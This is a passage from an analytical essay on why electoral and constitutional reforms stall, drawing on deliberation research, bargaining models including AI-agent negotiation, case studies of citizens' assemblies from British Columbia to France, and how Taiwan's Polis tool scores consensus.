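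*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation has this effect, using nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer the same questions again. Participants ranked options on 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy.

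The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options. In the example above, this share rises from two-thirds to 100%. In the polls, it rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The gain was 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and 12 points on three that had received somewhat more. The three most prominent issues showed no gain on average, and the share fell slightly on the two constitutional ones, which were whether Australia should become a republic and what should happen to the British monarchy.

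The share rose more among participants who knew more at the end. On the issues for which the researchers could measure knowledge, it rose by 0.15 in the better-informed half and by 0.05 in the other half. Even on the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.08 among the better informed but fell by 0.11 among the rest. This suggests that learning was at least part of the cause, although people who learn a lot in a weekend may also differ from others in other ways.

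Participants' agreement about their first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. But as List and colleagues put it, people came to agree more about what they were disagreeing about. That is still useful to a reformer, because a compromise can have a stable majority without consensus.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used computer simulations to question whether discussion tends to produce this order (summarised in PoliSciData's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*). When their simulated participants were strongly attached to their own opinions, deliberation could create cycles instead of removing them. Party negotiators probably resemble those participants more than members of a random sample do.

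It is also unclear how often cycles block reforms. Several researchers have argued that cycles are rare in practice, and a majority party can keep the status quo without a cycle. This effect of deliberation matters most when reformers already have the votes but disagree about which reform to pass.

### Support that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. Many people opposed them but hid their opposition, so nobody knew how many others felt the same.

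Something similar could happen in a governing coalition. Suppose its ten senior members decide by majority whether to support a reform. Seven privately favour it, but each will say so only if enough others do. The numbers they require are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each expects the others to stay silent, so nobody speaks and the reform appears to have no support.

Now an anonymous ballot shows that seven of the ten are in favour. Suppose each supporter concludes that at least two others will speak up. The first three on the list then do so. The fourth member, who requires three declarations, joins them, and the fifth, sixth and seventh follow in turn. The coalition adopts the reform, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

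If the fourth member had needed four others to declare first, instead of three, the process would have stopped at three declarations, three short of a majority. So one coalition can act while another with the same private support does not, and an outsider who knew only the ballot result could not tell which would act.

Anonymous online discussion could provide this kind of information about the public, and software makes it easy to collect opinions from very large groups. But politicians may also hide opposition. If some of the Belgian parties that publicly called for cuts to their own grants privately wanted to keep the money, revealing this would have shown that the reform had less support than it seemed to.

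### Proposals that nobody had considered

In models of blocked reform, incumbents usually choose from a short list of options. Rodrik argued in 2014 that this exaggerates the power of vested interests, because people's interests depend on their ideas about who they are, how the world works and what they can do. He paid most attention to ideas about what they can do. A new policy can let incumbents accept a change they would otherwise block, much as a new technology lets a factory produce more from the same materials.

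His main economic example is China. In the late 1970s, farmers had to deliver grain to the state at low fixed prices. Freeing all prices would have cost the state revenue and deprived urban workers of cheap food. The government instead kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell any surplus at market prices. Farmers gained a reason to produce more, while the groups that benefited from the old system kept what they had.

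South Africa's transition to democracy in 1994 is closer to institutional reform. The white minority feared that a government elected by the black majority would take its wealth, and a promise not to do so would have been hard to believe. Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld, whom Rodrik cites, argue that the new federal system made such a promise credible. The provinces controlled important public services, and their borders were drawn so that the white minority could expect to keep control of the Western Cape. If the national government taxed the minority too heavily, the Western Cape could cut services for its black residents. This protection was ugly, but it made the promise easier to believe without an outside enforcer.

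A new proposal can reduce L in the blocking condition L > pV. The incumbent that would lose 10 from a reform blocks it because it expects to lose only 5 by doing so. If the reform took effect only after two more elections, and the incumbent had a 40% chance of still being in politics by then, its expected loss from the reform would fall to 4 and it would let the reform pass. A new proposal can also add something the opponent wants. In the example with four veto players, D rejects any increase in the share of proportional seats, but it might accept a modest one in return for guaranteed seats for rural areas.

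Ordinary citizens may be well placed to suggest such designs because they have no seats to protect, and AI tools could help by quickly drafting and comparing many versions. But there is little direct historical support for this. The idea for China's two-track system came from illegal grain sales that officials noticed and legalised. Rodrik's list of sources for new policy ideas also includes political entrepreneurs, crises and copying from other countries, but not public deliberation.

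Designs that incumbents accept may also achieve less. The Chinese reform strengthened the Communist Party, and a delay of two elections gives a later parliament time to repeal the law before it takes effect. Reformers need to consider how much a reform would still achieve after it is changed to satisfy the people who could block it.

### Cheaper deals and broken promises

In politics as in markets, people may miss a good bargain because arranging it costs too much. If negotiating with each of the 51 doubtful voters cost five zlotys, the total of 255 would exceed the reform's net gain of 206. Several recent works argue that AI will soon reduce such costs sharply. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. *The Coasean Singularity?* analyses how this would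 affect digital markets in which AI agents search, negotiate and buy for their users.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies the idea to public decisions. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents. A delivery company could pay the residents of a street for the right to drive diesel trucks through it, and would choose another route if they asked for too much. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

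This would help with the problem Olson described. If each of Belgium's 11.7 million residents pledged 50 cents to a campaign for cheaper parties, the campaign would have almost €6 million. But Krier is too quick to conclude that agents would solve the whole problem. An agent that served its owner's financial interests might advise them to let others pay. Faster communication doesn't remove that temptation, although pledges that take effect only when enough people join can make it easier to start.

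Veto players can often already negotiate with little effort. The seven parties in Belgium's coalition had professional negotiators who met regularly. More efficient talks might have saved them time, but each party would still have had money to lose.

Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* gives a more fundamental reply. It argues that inefficient policies survive because they serve the people in power, and that bargaining can't remove them because no outside body can force rulers to keep their promises. Even if AI agents reduced the cost of negotiating with the doubtful voters from 255 zlotys to nothing, the promise of compensation would be no more binding.

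Krier accepts that this is a difficult problem. He answers that public records of deals would make breaking them politically damaging, and that automated auditing could help hold governments to account. In terms of the blocking condition, this would add a penalty for breaking promises to the penalty for blocking reforms. That could work where courts and elections already constrain governments. It would be much less effective where a reform gives one side lasting control over the courts and the electoral rules, since that side could then control the auditors too.

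### Cover for politicians

Even a politician who privately supports a reform may fear being blamed for it. Voters tend to suspect the motives of anyone who wants to change the electoral system, often with good reason.

In *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1995), Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi studied how voters judge a policy when they aren't sure what it would do. Voters can learn something from who proposes it, so an unlikely sponsor can be more effective than an obvious one. US President Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist, so few people could suspect him of sympathy for communism when he visited China in 1972.

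Their model concerns politicians, but the same reasoning can apply to a citizens' assembly. Suppose voters think a new electoral system is equally likely to be good or bad for the country. A party that would gain seats from it would propose it either way, so its proposal leaves the probability that the system is good at 50%. An assembly whose members would gain no seats might recommend 80% of good reforms and 20% of bad ones. If voters know this, its recommendation raises that probability to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%.

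An incumbent can then support the reform with less risk. Let s be the added chance of losing office because of a vote in favour. The incumbent will block the reform if L + sV > pV. With L = 10, V = 100, p = 0.15 and s = 0.08, the incumbent's expected loss is 18 from supporting the reform and 15 from blocking it, so the incumbent blocks. If the assembly's recommendation reduces s to 0.02, the expected loss from supporting the reform falls to 12 and the incumbent no longer blocks it. The harm the reform does to the incumbent and the penalty for blocking it are both unchanged.

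This kind of cover helps most when politicians are already close to supporting a reform. If L were 20, the incumbent would block the reform even if supporting it carried no electoral risk. Cover also depends on voters having heard of the assembly and believing it was independent. A panel whose members the government appears to have chosen for their opinions would provide little protection and might make voters more suspicious.

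### People with stakes may not tell the truth

All these effects weaken if people misrepresent what they know or want. Members of a citizens' assembly may have little reason to do so when discussing electoral rules, but party negotiators have a lot to gain from it.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, modelled a committee whose members each have private information and debate before they vote. They found that if a decision must be unanimous, members can be expected to share everything they know only when it is common knowledge that they always want the same outcome. Under majority rule, members who want different outcomes can sometimes still debate honestly, provided they are unsure of each other's preferences.

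Under unanimity, evidence that a proposal would hurt even one party can be enough to block it. A negotiator who wants electoral reform may have a poll showing that it would lose a coalition partner three seats. Since that partner can veto the reform, the negotiator has good reason to hide the poll. The partner can foresee this and will give less weight to any encouraging figures the negotiator does share. The same problem arises when parliament formally decides by majority but the reform needs the consent of several veto players.

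Bargaining over compensation gives people a similar reason to exaggerate. The 51 doubtful voters expect to lose about 39 zlotys between them, and the certain winners expect to gain 245, so the winners could cover those losses and still come out ahead. Under majority rule, the winners need only two of the 51 votes and can turn to someone else if one voter asks for too much. If everyone has a veto, each voter can hold out for more. If all 51 demanded five zlotys each, the total would be 255, more than the winners expect to gain, and the deal would fail even though everyone could have gained from one.

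Krier suggests that people could privately tell a program the lowest payment they would accept. The program would then make one offer for the group and pay everyone the same amount. He thinks people would be honest because exaggerating could prevent the deal without raising their own payment. But if everyone must agree, the common payment has to satisfy the most demanding member, who can raise it by asking for more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that the difficulty is general. When a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

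Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they name, or making a coalition that vetoes a project pay for the losses it causes. Either rule would discourage exaggeration. But applying either one to parties in parliament would itself be an institutional reform, and the parties would have to agree to it.

### Obstacles that remain

Some obstacles would remain even if everyone were honest and well informed. In the hypothetical parliament described earlier, party A knows that it would lose 15 seats under proportional representation, and it understands the options. Political cover would not help, because the party fears the new system more than being blamed for supporting it. Unless the reform is redesigned so that the party loses less, the party's leaders will give way only if they expect blocking the reform to hurt them more in the next election than the new system would.

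It's also not obvious how deliberation would sway veto players who don't face voters. A constitutional court that considers a reform unlawful may change its mind if it hears a better legal argument, but the reform's popularity isn't supposed to affect its decision. Another limit is that people can learn some things about a reform only by living under it, not by discussing it. A temporary trial might let them do so, if the people with vetoes allow one.

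## What citizens' assemblies have achieved on institutional reform

Most of the evidence on whether deliberation can help blocked institutional reforms move forward comes from citizens' assemblies that used no AI. Since 2004, governments in Canada, Europe and Asia have asked randomly chosen citizens about voting systems, parliaments and constitutions. Any claim that AI would improve the prospects of such reforms should be judged against this record. Few of the assemblies led to a change in who holds power, and the rest failed at different points and for different reasons.

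### British Columbia's three referendums

The government of British Columbia, a Canadian province, created an assembly on the province's electoral system in April 2003. According to Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010), the assembly consisted of a man and a woman randomly selected from each of the 79 electoral districts, two First Nations members and a chair. In December 2004 it proposed replacing single-member districts with the single transferable vote (STV). Under STV, voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members, and each party's share of the seats is usually fairly close to its share of the votes.

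The governing Liberals had taken up electoral reform while in opposition. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) traces their interest to the 1996 election, which the New Democratic Party (NDP) won with 3% fewer votes than the Liberals. In 2001 the same system gave the Liberals 77 of the 79 seats for 57% of the vote, and many in the party lost interest in changing it.

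For STV to pass in the referendum of May 2005, the law required 60% of the votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 districts. STV won majorities in 77 districts but only 57.69% of the votes, so it failed. The Liberals had won almost every seat in 2001 with about the same share of the vote.

Pilon regards the 60% rule as obstruction. Many observers saw it as the premier's concession to cabinet opponents of reform. The government also spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on publicity for the referendum. Other Canadian scholars deny that the government designed these measures to ensure defeat. A high threshold also has a legitimate purpose, to stop a narrow, temporary majority from rewriting the electoral rules. STV won a majority of the votes cast, which would have been enough under a simple-majority rule. But its opponents might have campaigned harder under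 that rule, since many politicians had expected the public to ignore the proposal.

The government called a second referendum on STV for May 2009, with the same percentage thresholds. STV received 39.09% of the votes and won in eight of 85 districts. *Who Killed BC-STV?* (Carty, Cutler and Fournier, 2009) compared surveys from 2005 and 2009. Liberal voters had split evenly in 2005, but only one in five supported STV in 2009. Support among NDP and Green voters fell by less than five percentage points and stayed above 60%.

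In 2009 voters answered an average of 2.5 out of six factual questions about STV correctly, only slightly more than in 2005. But Liberal voters had become more favourable to single-party majorities, which had by then kept their party in power for eight years. Pilon adds that the 2005 election had restored the usual contest between the Liberals and the NDP, so supporters of both parties had less reason to fear the existing system. Knowledge of the assembly had increased support for STV in 2005 but hardly affected the vote in 2009.

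The ballot also changed, from a yes-or-no question in 2005 on a system that the assembly had "recommended" to a choice in 2009 between the existing system and one that the assembly had "proposed". Carty and colleagues could explain about two-thirds of the fall in support, and they suspect that the new wording contributed to the rest.

The province held a third referendum in 2018. No assembly had prepared the alternatives this time, and reform needed only a simple majority to pass. Miljan reports in *Referendum Blues* that turnout was 42% and that 61.3% voted to keep the existing system. The remaining 38.7% voted for reform, almost exactly the same share as in 2009. This suggests that the assembly's support was adding few votes for reform by 2009, although the two referendums differed in many other ways.

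### Ontario, and a better result in New Zealand

While in opposition, Ontario's Liberals also promised to look at electoral reform. They won a majority of seats in 2003 with 46% of the vote and set up an assembly of 103 citizens late in their term. In April 2007 a member told the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2007) that the citizens had voted 94 to 8 for a mixed-member proportional system, in which extra seats from party lists make up for disproportionate results in the districts.

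The government set the rules for the referendum. LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero (2008), in *The Quiet Referendum*, note that it introduced a 60% threshold part way through, after the assembly's members and staff had agreed to take part. A select committee of the legislature had recommended that the legislature have the final say on the referendum question, but the government's bill gave that power to the cabinet. A member protested this in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (2006).

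Even a referendum victory would not have guaranteed reform. The Government of Ontario's *Electoral System Referendum Act, 2007* (2007) made the result binding if the new system won 60% of all votes and a majority in at least 64 districts. The next government would then have had to introduce legislation by the end of 2008, but the Act did not oblige the legislature to pass it.

These safeguards turned out not to matter, since only 36.9% voted for change, according to *Ontario's Referendum on Proportional Representation*, published by the Canadian policy research institute IRPP. Pilon reports that a poll halfway through the campaign found that 47% of respondents knew nothing about the choices and another 41% knew very little. Media coverage was mostly hostile or absent. The premier took no position, and some ministers spoke in favour of reform while others kept quiet. LeDuc and colleagues fairly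 defend the premier's silence, since critics could have accused a government that endorsed the proposal of designing the assembly to produce it. But by staying silent, the premier also had nothing to lose if the reform failed.

LeDuc and colleagues contrast Ontario with New Zealand, where an expert royal commission recommended the same type of system in 1986. Most members of parliament in both large parties disliked the idea, but Labour promised a referendum in 1987 and failed to hold one. The opposition National Party attacked Labour for this and promised its own referendum. National then won the 1990 election and could not easily back out of its promise. In a non-binding vote in 1992, 84.7% of voters wanted change and 70.5% preferred the commission's system to the other alternatives. In a second referendum in 1993, 53.9% chose the new system over the old one, and it took effect automatically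 under the referendum law.

If British Columbia and New Zealand had swapped decision rules, British Columbia's reform would have passed and New Zealand's would have fallen short of the 60% threshold. New Zealand's parties also faced something close to a real penalty for blocking reform, because each large party could gain votes by accusing the other of breaking its word. New Zealand is only one country, but it shows that reform can win without a citizens' assembly when party competition and the decision rule favour it.

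### A Dutch proposal that threatened party leaders

In 2006, a minister from D66, a small party that favours democratic reform, set up a Dutch citizens' assembly with 140 members, half of them women. The Netherlands already had proportional representation, and the assembly wanted to keep it. *Bestuurlijke vernieuwing* ("Administrative renewal"), a 2008 letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties), describes the assembly's proposal and explains why the cabinet rejected it.

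The assembly wanted to let people vote either for a party's whole list or for one candidate on it. Suppose a party wins ten seats, with 60% of its votes going to the list and 40% to individual candidates. Six seats would go to the candidates at the top of the list, and the other four to the remaining candidates with the most personal votes. Under the existing rules, candidates low on a list can overtake others only if their personal votes pass a threshold, so the party's order usually decides who gets in.

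The cabinet's main complaint was that the reform would reduce parties' influence over who represents them and might set candidates of the same party against each other. The reform would hardly have changed how many seats each party won, though a new formula for leftover seats would have helped small parties slightly. The cabinet objected to that too, because larger parties make it easier to form stable coalitions.

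The assembly had also lost its patron, D66, which left the government in the summer of 2006. The caretaker cabinet that received the report in December declined to take a position on it, according to the ministry's earlier *Bestuurlijke vernieuwing* (2006). The next cabinet did not reply until April 2008. Nobody had promised a referendum, so the cabinet could stop the reform without relying on a referendum threshold. It called parliament the real "citizens' forum" and said that politicians could commit themselves only to the process, not to adopting an assembly's recommendations.

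The governing parties did not all agree. In a September 2008 debate, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Bestuurlijke vernieuwing* (2008), the Christian Democrat speaker warned against a politics of personalities. The Labour speaker, from the same coalition, regretted the government's reluctance to pursue democratic reform. No majority of coalition parties forced a decision.

Party leaders' interest in protecting their power over candidates may not fully explain the rejection. The Raad van State (2022), the government's independent legal adviser, whose members had no places on a party list to protect, made similar objections when a later government revived the idea in a bill. It argued that the bill weakened parties, gave a vote for a candidate more weight than a vote for a list, and would not solve the representation problem that the government had identified. In July 2022 the interior minister,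 Bruins Slot, planned to rewrite the core of the bill and submit it in the first half of 2023. The Dutch elections of 2023 and 2025 still used the old rules.

### An assembly that Canada's parliament refused

In February 2024 Canada's House of Commons rejected, by 220 votes to 101, a non-binding motion to create a national citizens' assembly on electoral reform. Lisa Marie Barron, an NDP member, had proposed it. Most Liberals and nearly all Conservatives voted against it. These two parties take turns governing under the present electoral system.

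The members could only guess what an assembly would recommend, but British Columbia's and Ontario's assemblies gave them some idea, since both had proposed proportional systems. A large party risks least by stopping such a reform before anyone has recommended it. Few voters will notice if an assembly never meets, whereas a government that rejects an assembly's report may have to explain itself to the people who wrote it.

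### Constitutional change in Iceland, Ireland and Mongolia

Iceland went further than the other countries in letting outsiders draft a constitution. After the banking collapse of 2008, a left-wing government organised a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, to discuss the values a new constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled that election over procedural faults, so parliament appointed the drafters itself, choosing nearly all of them from the winners. The drafters were therefore not a citizens' assembly, although they built on the work of one.

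Iceland's Constitutional Council delivered a draft constitution in July 2011. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, with turnout just under half, about two-thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution. A similar share supported giving every vote equal weight, which would have reduced the extra representation of rural areas. An even larger majority wanted natural resources that were not privately owned to become national property, which worried the owners of fishing quotas.

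Constitutional amendments in Iceland have to pass in two parliaments, one before and one after an election. The government ran out of time before the election of April 2013, while the opposition spoke at length against the bill. The centre-right parties that won did not want the draft, and the new parliament did not take it up. The referendum was advisory and removed no one's veto, so a party that expected to win the election could block the draft by waiting.

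Ireland is the best-known success. In 2012, a coalition of Fine Gael and the Labour Party set up a Constitutional Convention with 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The convention recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in May 2015. A later Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Wichers writes in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that the assembly's 99 randomly selected members helped break political inertia and that around 66% of voters accepted the change in 2018.

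These votes changed people's lives without threatening any politician's seat. The abortion amendment gave legislators more power, because it let parliament regulate a matter that the constitution had largely settled.

Proposals about political power did less well. On the blog politicalreform.ie, David Farrell, the Convention's research director, tabulated the government's responses up to July 2018. The Convention had made ten recommendations on the electoral system. The government promised an electoral commission and wanted it to deal with four others, on matters such as voter registration. It rejected the remaining five, including larger constituencies, which would help small parties, and a right for citizens to initiate legislation or referendums. Ireland set up the commission in 2023. By the presidential election of October 2025, it had still not held referendums on lowering the voting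 age or letting emigrants vote in presidential elections.

Farrell's table also contains an exception, a set of 12 recommendations on how the Dáil, the lower house, should work. The government never formally answered them, but the Dáil adopted most of them in June 2016. An election that February had left no party or coalition with a majority. The government could no longer control the chamber, so it probably had less to lose from rules that strengthened other members.

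Support from politicians does not guarantee success either. Voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidents by 73% to 27% in 2015. In March 2024, following an assembly on gender equality, the government asked them to widen the constitution's definition of the family and replace its reference to women's duties in the home. About 68% rejected the first change and 74% the second, although nearly all the large parties supported both. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to support care, but the government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support it. The result doesn't show whether voters would have accepted the assembly's own version.

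Since 2017, Mongolian law has required a Deliberative Poll before parliament can amend the constitution. The first poll brought 669 people to the parliament building in April of that year. Support for a second chamber fell sharply during the discussion, and the amendments parliament passed in 2019 did not include one.

Those amendments limited presidents to a single six-year term and gave the prime minister more control over the cabinet. The Mongolian People's Party had won 65 of the 76 seats in 2016, more than the three-quarters it needed to amend the constitution, while the president came from its main rival. The constitutional court later held that the new term limit barred the sitting president from running again. So an incumbent lost power, but the parliamentary majority had good reason to weaken him. After another Deliberative Poll in 2023, parliament enlarged itself to 126 seats and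 made 48 of them proportional. Because it was adding 50 seats, it could do this without removing existing ones.

### Who stood to lose

| Proposal | Who stood to lose power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| STV in British Columbia | Both large parties, above all the governing Liberals | Missed the threshold in 2005, lost in 2009 |
| Mixed-member system in Ontario | Both large parties | Lost the referendum |
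| More weight for candidate votes in the Netherlands | Party leaderships | Cabinet refused |
| New constitution in Iceland | Parties strong in rural areas | Parliament never enacted it |
| Larger constituencies in Ireland | Large parties | Government refused |
| New rules for the Dáil | The cabinet, which had already lost its majority | Mostly adopted |
| Same-sex marriage and abortion in Ireland | No party | Enacted after referendums |
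| Single presidential term in Mongolia | The president, a rival of the majority | Enacted |
| Larger parliament in Mongolia | Few sitting members | Enacted |

None of the reforms that passed took much power from the people who had to pass them, which fits the blocking condition. British Columbia came closest to an exception. Its governing party let voters decide on a change that would probably have lost the party seats, but required 60% of the vote for approval.

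These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and who stands to lose from a reform is partly a matter of judgement. British Columbia's Liberals, for example, might have gained from STV in an election like that of 1996. Party interests also cannot explain Ireland's referendum defeats in 2024 or its vote on the presidential age, where voters rejected proposals that politicians had accepted.

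### France's promise to pass proposals on unfiltered

If incumbents block recommendations after seeing them, an obvious remedy is to make them promise beforehand not to. France tried this with a climate policy convention of 150 citizens, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, after the Yellow Vest protests. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit its proposals "without any filter" for adoption by parliament, by executive decree or by referendum. The promise divided the National Assembly. Some deputies insisted that randomly selected citizens should never replace debate among elected representatives, while others thought the convention would improve parliament's work.

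France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. President Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a 4% levy on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministries and parliament then rewrote many of the proposals he had accepted. In March 2021 the French environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had taken up 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered or weakened 37%, and rejected 53%.

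Most of these proposals concerned policy, but one would have added environmental protection to the first article of the constitution. Macron promised a referendum on it, though under the procedure he chose, both chambers of parliament first had to pass the same text. He could promise not to filter the proposals himself, but he could not promise this for the Senate, where the right-wing opposition had a majority. The National Assembly wanted the state to "guarantee" environmental protection. The Senate feared the legal consequences of that verb and replaced it. The government gave up in July 2021.

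### How counting rules change the score

France's uptake was 98% counting the proposals the president accepted, 47% counting those the government adopted unchanged or in a weaker form, and 10% counting only those it adopted unchanged. The 98% figure measures the president's response, and a government that wants to look cooperative will prefer it. The 10% figure is too strict for many purposes, since any legislature will edit a text before it becomes law. The 47% figure depends on a judgement about how much a proposal can change and still count as the same proposal.

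Ireland's success rate depends on how it is measured. Farrell found at least some progress on eight of the Convention's ten topics by July 2018, which suggests a rate of 80%. But only marriage and Dáil reform had by then led to changes that were largely in force, so a stricter count gives 20%. Counting recommendations instead of topics would give Dáil procedure, with 12 recommendations, six times the weight of same-sex marriage, with two. The date also matters, because voters removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution in October 2018, three months after Farrell's table.

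### What the larger studies measured

*Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a 2020 OECD report, provides the best-known cross-national figures. It collected 289 deliberative processes, mostly from member countries, and had information on what happened to the recommendations in 55 of them. Authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 processes, and none in 11%. These figures look far better than the record on electoral reform.

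The sample explains some of the difference. According to Chwalisz, who led the OECD's work, the OECD included a process only if it had at least one full day of face-to-face meetings and chose participants by stratified lottery. A public authority also had to have started it, and decision makers had to have agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. That excludes assemblies that citizens' groups organised without official backing. Outcomes are also missing for 234 of the 289 processes, and authorities that ignored the recommendations may have had less reason to track what happened to them. Most of the processes dealt with local or practical matters such as planning, health and infrastructure.

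*Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced 571 proposals from several kinds of local participatory process in Spain, including participatory budgets. It used a multilevel model to separate differences between proposals from differences between the processes that produced them. Authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support within the municipality. Proposals from well-designed processes did somewhat better, but the features of the proposal itself mattered most. Changes to electoral rules challenge existing arrangements more than almost anything a Spanish town would discuss, so the finding suggests their chances are low, although the study did not measure those chances directly.

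Broader reviews give better evidence on what assemblies need to influence policy than on how often they do. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies* draws on 66 studies from 24 countries and reports 19 findings, each supported by at least three studies. Three studies can establish that an effect occurs, but not how often. Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* (2021) concludes that recommendations are unlikely to influence policy without backing from governments and parliaments. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in such processes, describes the institutional impact of democratic innovations as limited, with many remaining one-off experiments.

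None of these sources gives a success rate for institutional reforms alone. Such a rate would be based on perhaps only one or two dozen national or provincial cases.

### Governments choose what assemblies discuss

Even a perfect count of uptake would not measure what assemblies cause, because governments usually decide whether to hold one, when, and on what subject. Some may call an assembly to win support for a reform they already lean towards, in which case uptake overstates the assembly's influence. Others may want to keep an awkward subject off the agenda for a year, and uptake then understates that influence.

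Suppose a government sends some reforms to assemblies because it supports those reforms, and the assemblies raise the share that pass from 70% to 75%. It sends other reforms to assemblies to postpone them, and the share that pass rises from 5% to 15%. Of the reforms that never go to an assembly, 10% pass.

| The government's choice of subjects | Uptake | Apparent gain over other reforms | True gain |
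|---|---|---|---|
| Only reforms it likes | 75% | 65 points | 5 points |
| Half of each kind | 45% | 35 points | 7.5 points |
| Only reforms it wants to postpone | 15% | 5 points | 10 points |

In this example, the assemblies with the lowest uptake did the most good, but someone who looked only at the uptake column would conclude that they did the least.

In Ireland, Labour had wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage before the Convention met, while Fine Gael was more hesitant. A reader who commented on Farrell's tables suggested that the assemblies merely provided political cover for referendums that junior coalition partners had demanded and that might otherwise have caused trouble in the senior party's conservative wing. The reader also pointed out that the public already favoured the changes. If this is right, Ireland might have legalised same-sex marriage without a convention, perhaps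 a few years later. But providing political cover is one way deliberation is supposed to help, so the objection may only change the explanation of how the Convention worked.

Ohren and colleagues mention the possibility that assemblies lend symbolic legitimacy to decisions governments have already made. High uptake would then be easy to achieve and would not show that the assembly had influence. Postponement is harder to prove because governments rarely admit to it. Ontario's government waited until late in its term to set up its assembly, but poor planning or other priorities could also explain the delay.

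The reforms that incumbents fear most may never reach an assembly. Canada's 2024 vote does not lower any estimate of how often governments adopt assemblies' recommendations, because the proposed assembly never met and so made none. Restrictions on an assembly's agenda can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

Ireland's Convention sent recommendations on marriage and on electoral rules to the same government, which treated them very differently. The decision to hold a convention can't explain that difference. But the proposals also differed in popularity, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to politicians' fear of losing power.

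A stronger test would randomly choose which reforms from a list of stalled ones go to an assembly. If those reforms later passed more often than the others, the assemblies would be the likely reason. Governments have little incentive to agree to this, because they would lose their choice of subject and the draw could send an assembly reforms they would rather not discuss.

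## Polis and Taiwan's record in turning online agreement into law

Taiwan has used an online tool called Polis and a consultation process called vTaiwan to try to find agreement among thousands of people at once, whereas a citizens' assembly seldom has more than 200 members. Almost all of the consultations concerned policy rather than institutional reform, and some led to new laws. Supporters of digital democracy often cite the results as proof that software can break a political deadlock, but the most famous consultations look less impressive a few years later.

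### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source website that a small team in Seattle began developing in 2012. An organiser starts a conversation by writing a question and some short statements. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had prepared a median of 23 statements before voting began.

Polis participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to each other. Audrey Tang, a programmer and activist who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that preventing replies gives trolls much less reason to troll.

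Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain what the software does with the votes:

1. It puts them in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not voted on a statement, the software fills in that statement's average.
2. It reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
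3. It sorts the points on the map into between two and five groups, and chooses the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated.
4. It scores each statement by how far all the groups agree with it.

For the score, the software first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree. If N members of a group have voted on a statement and A of them agreed, the estimate is (A + 1)/(N + 2). The added 1 and 2 set it to one half when nobody has voted. The software then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

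score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

Suppose six people vote on three statements about ride-hailing. The real software needs many more people, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Participant | Group | Ban the app | Let private cars carry passengers | Require insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | A | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | A | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | +1 | 0 | −1 |
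| 5 | B | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | B | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Score | | 5/6 × 1/4 = 0.21 | 1/6 × 3/4 = 0.13 | 3/6 × 3/4 = 0.38 |

Four of the six people support a ban and four support compulsory insurance, so a simple count would rank the two proposals equally. Insurance scores much higher because it has supporters in both groups. As the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

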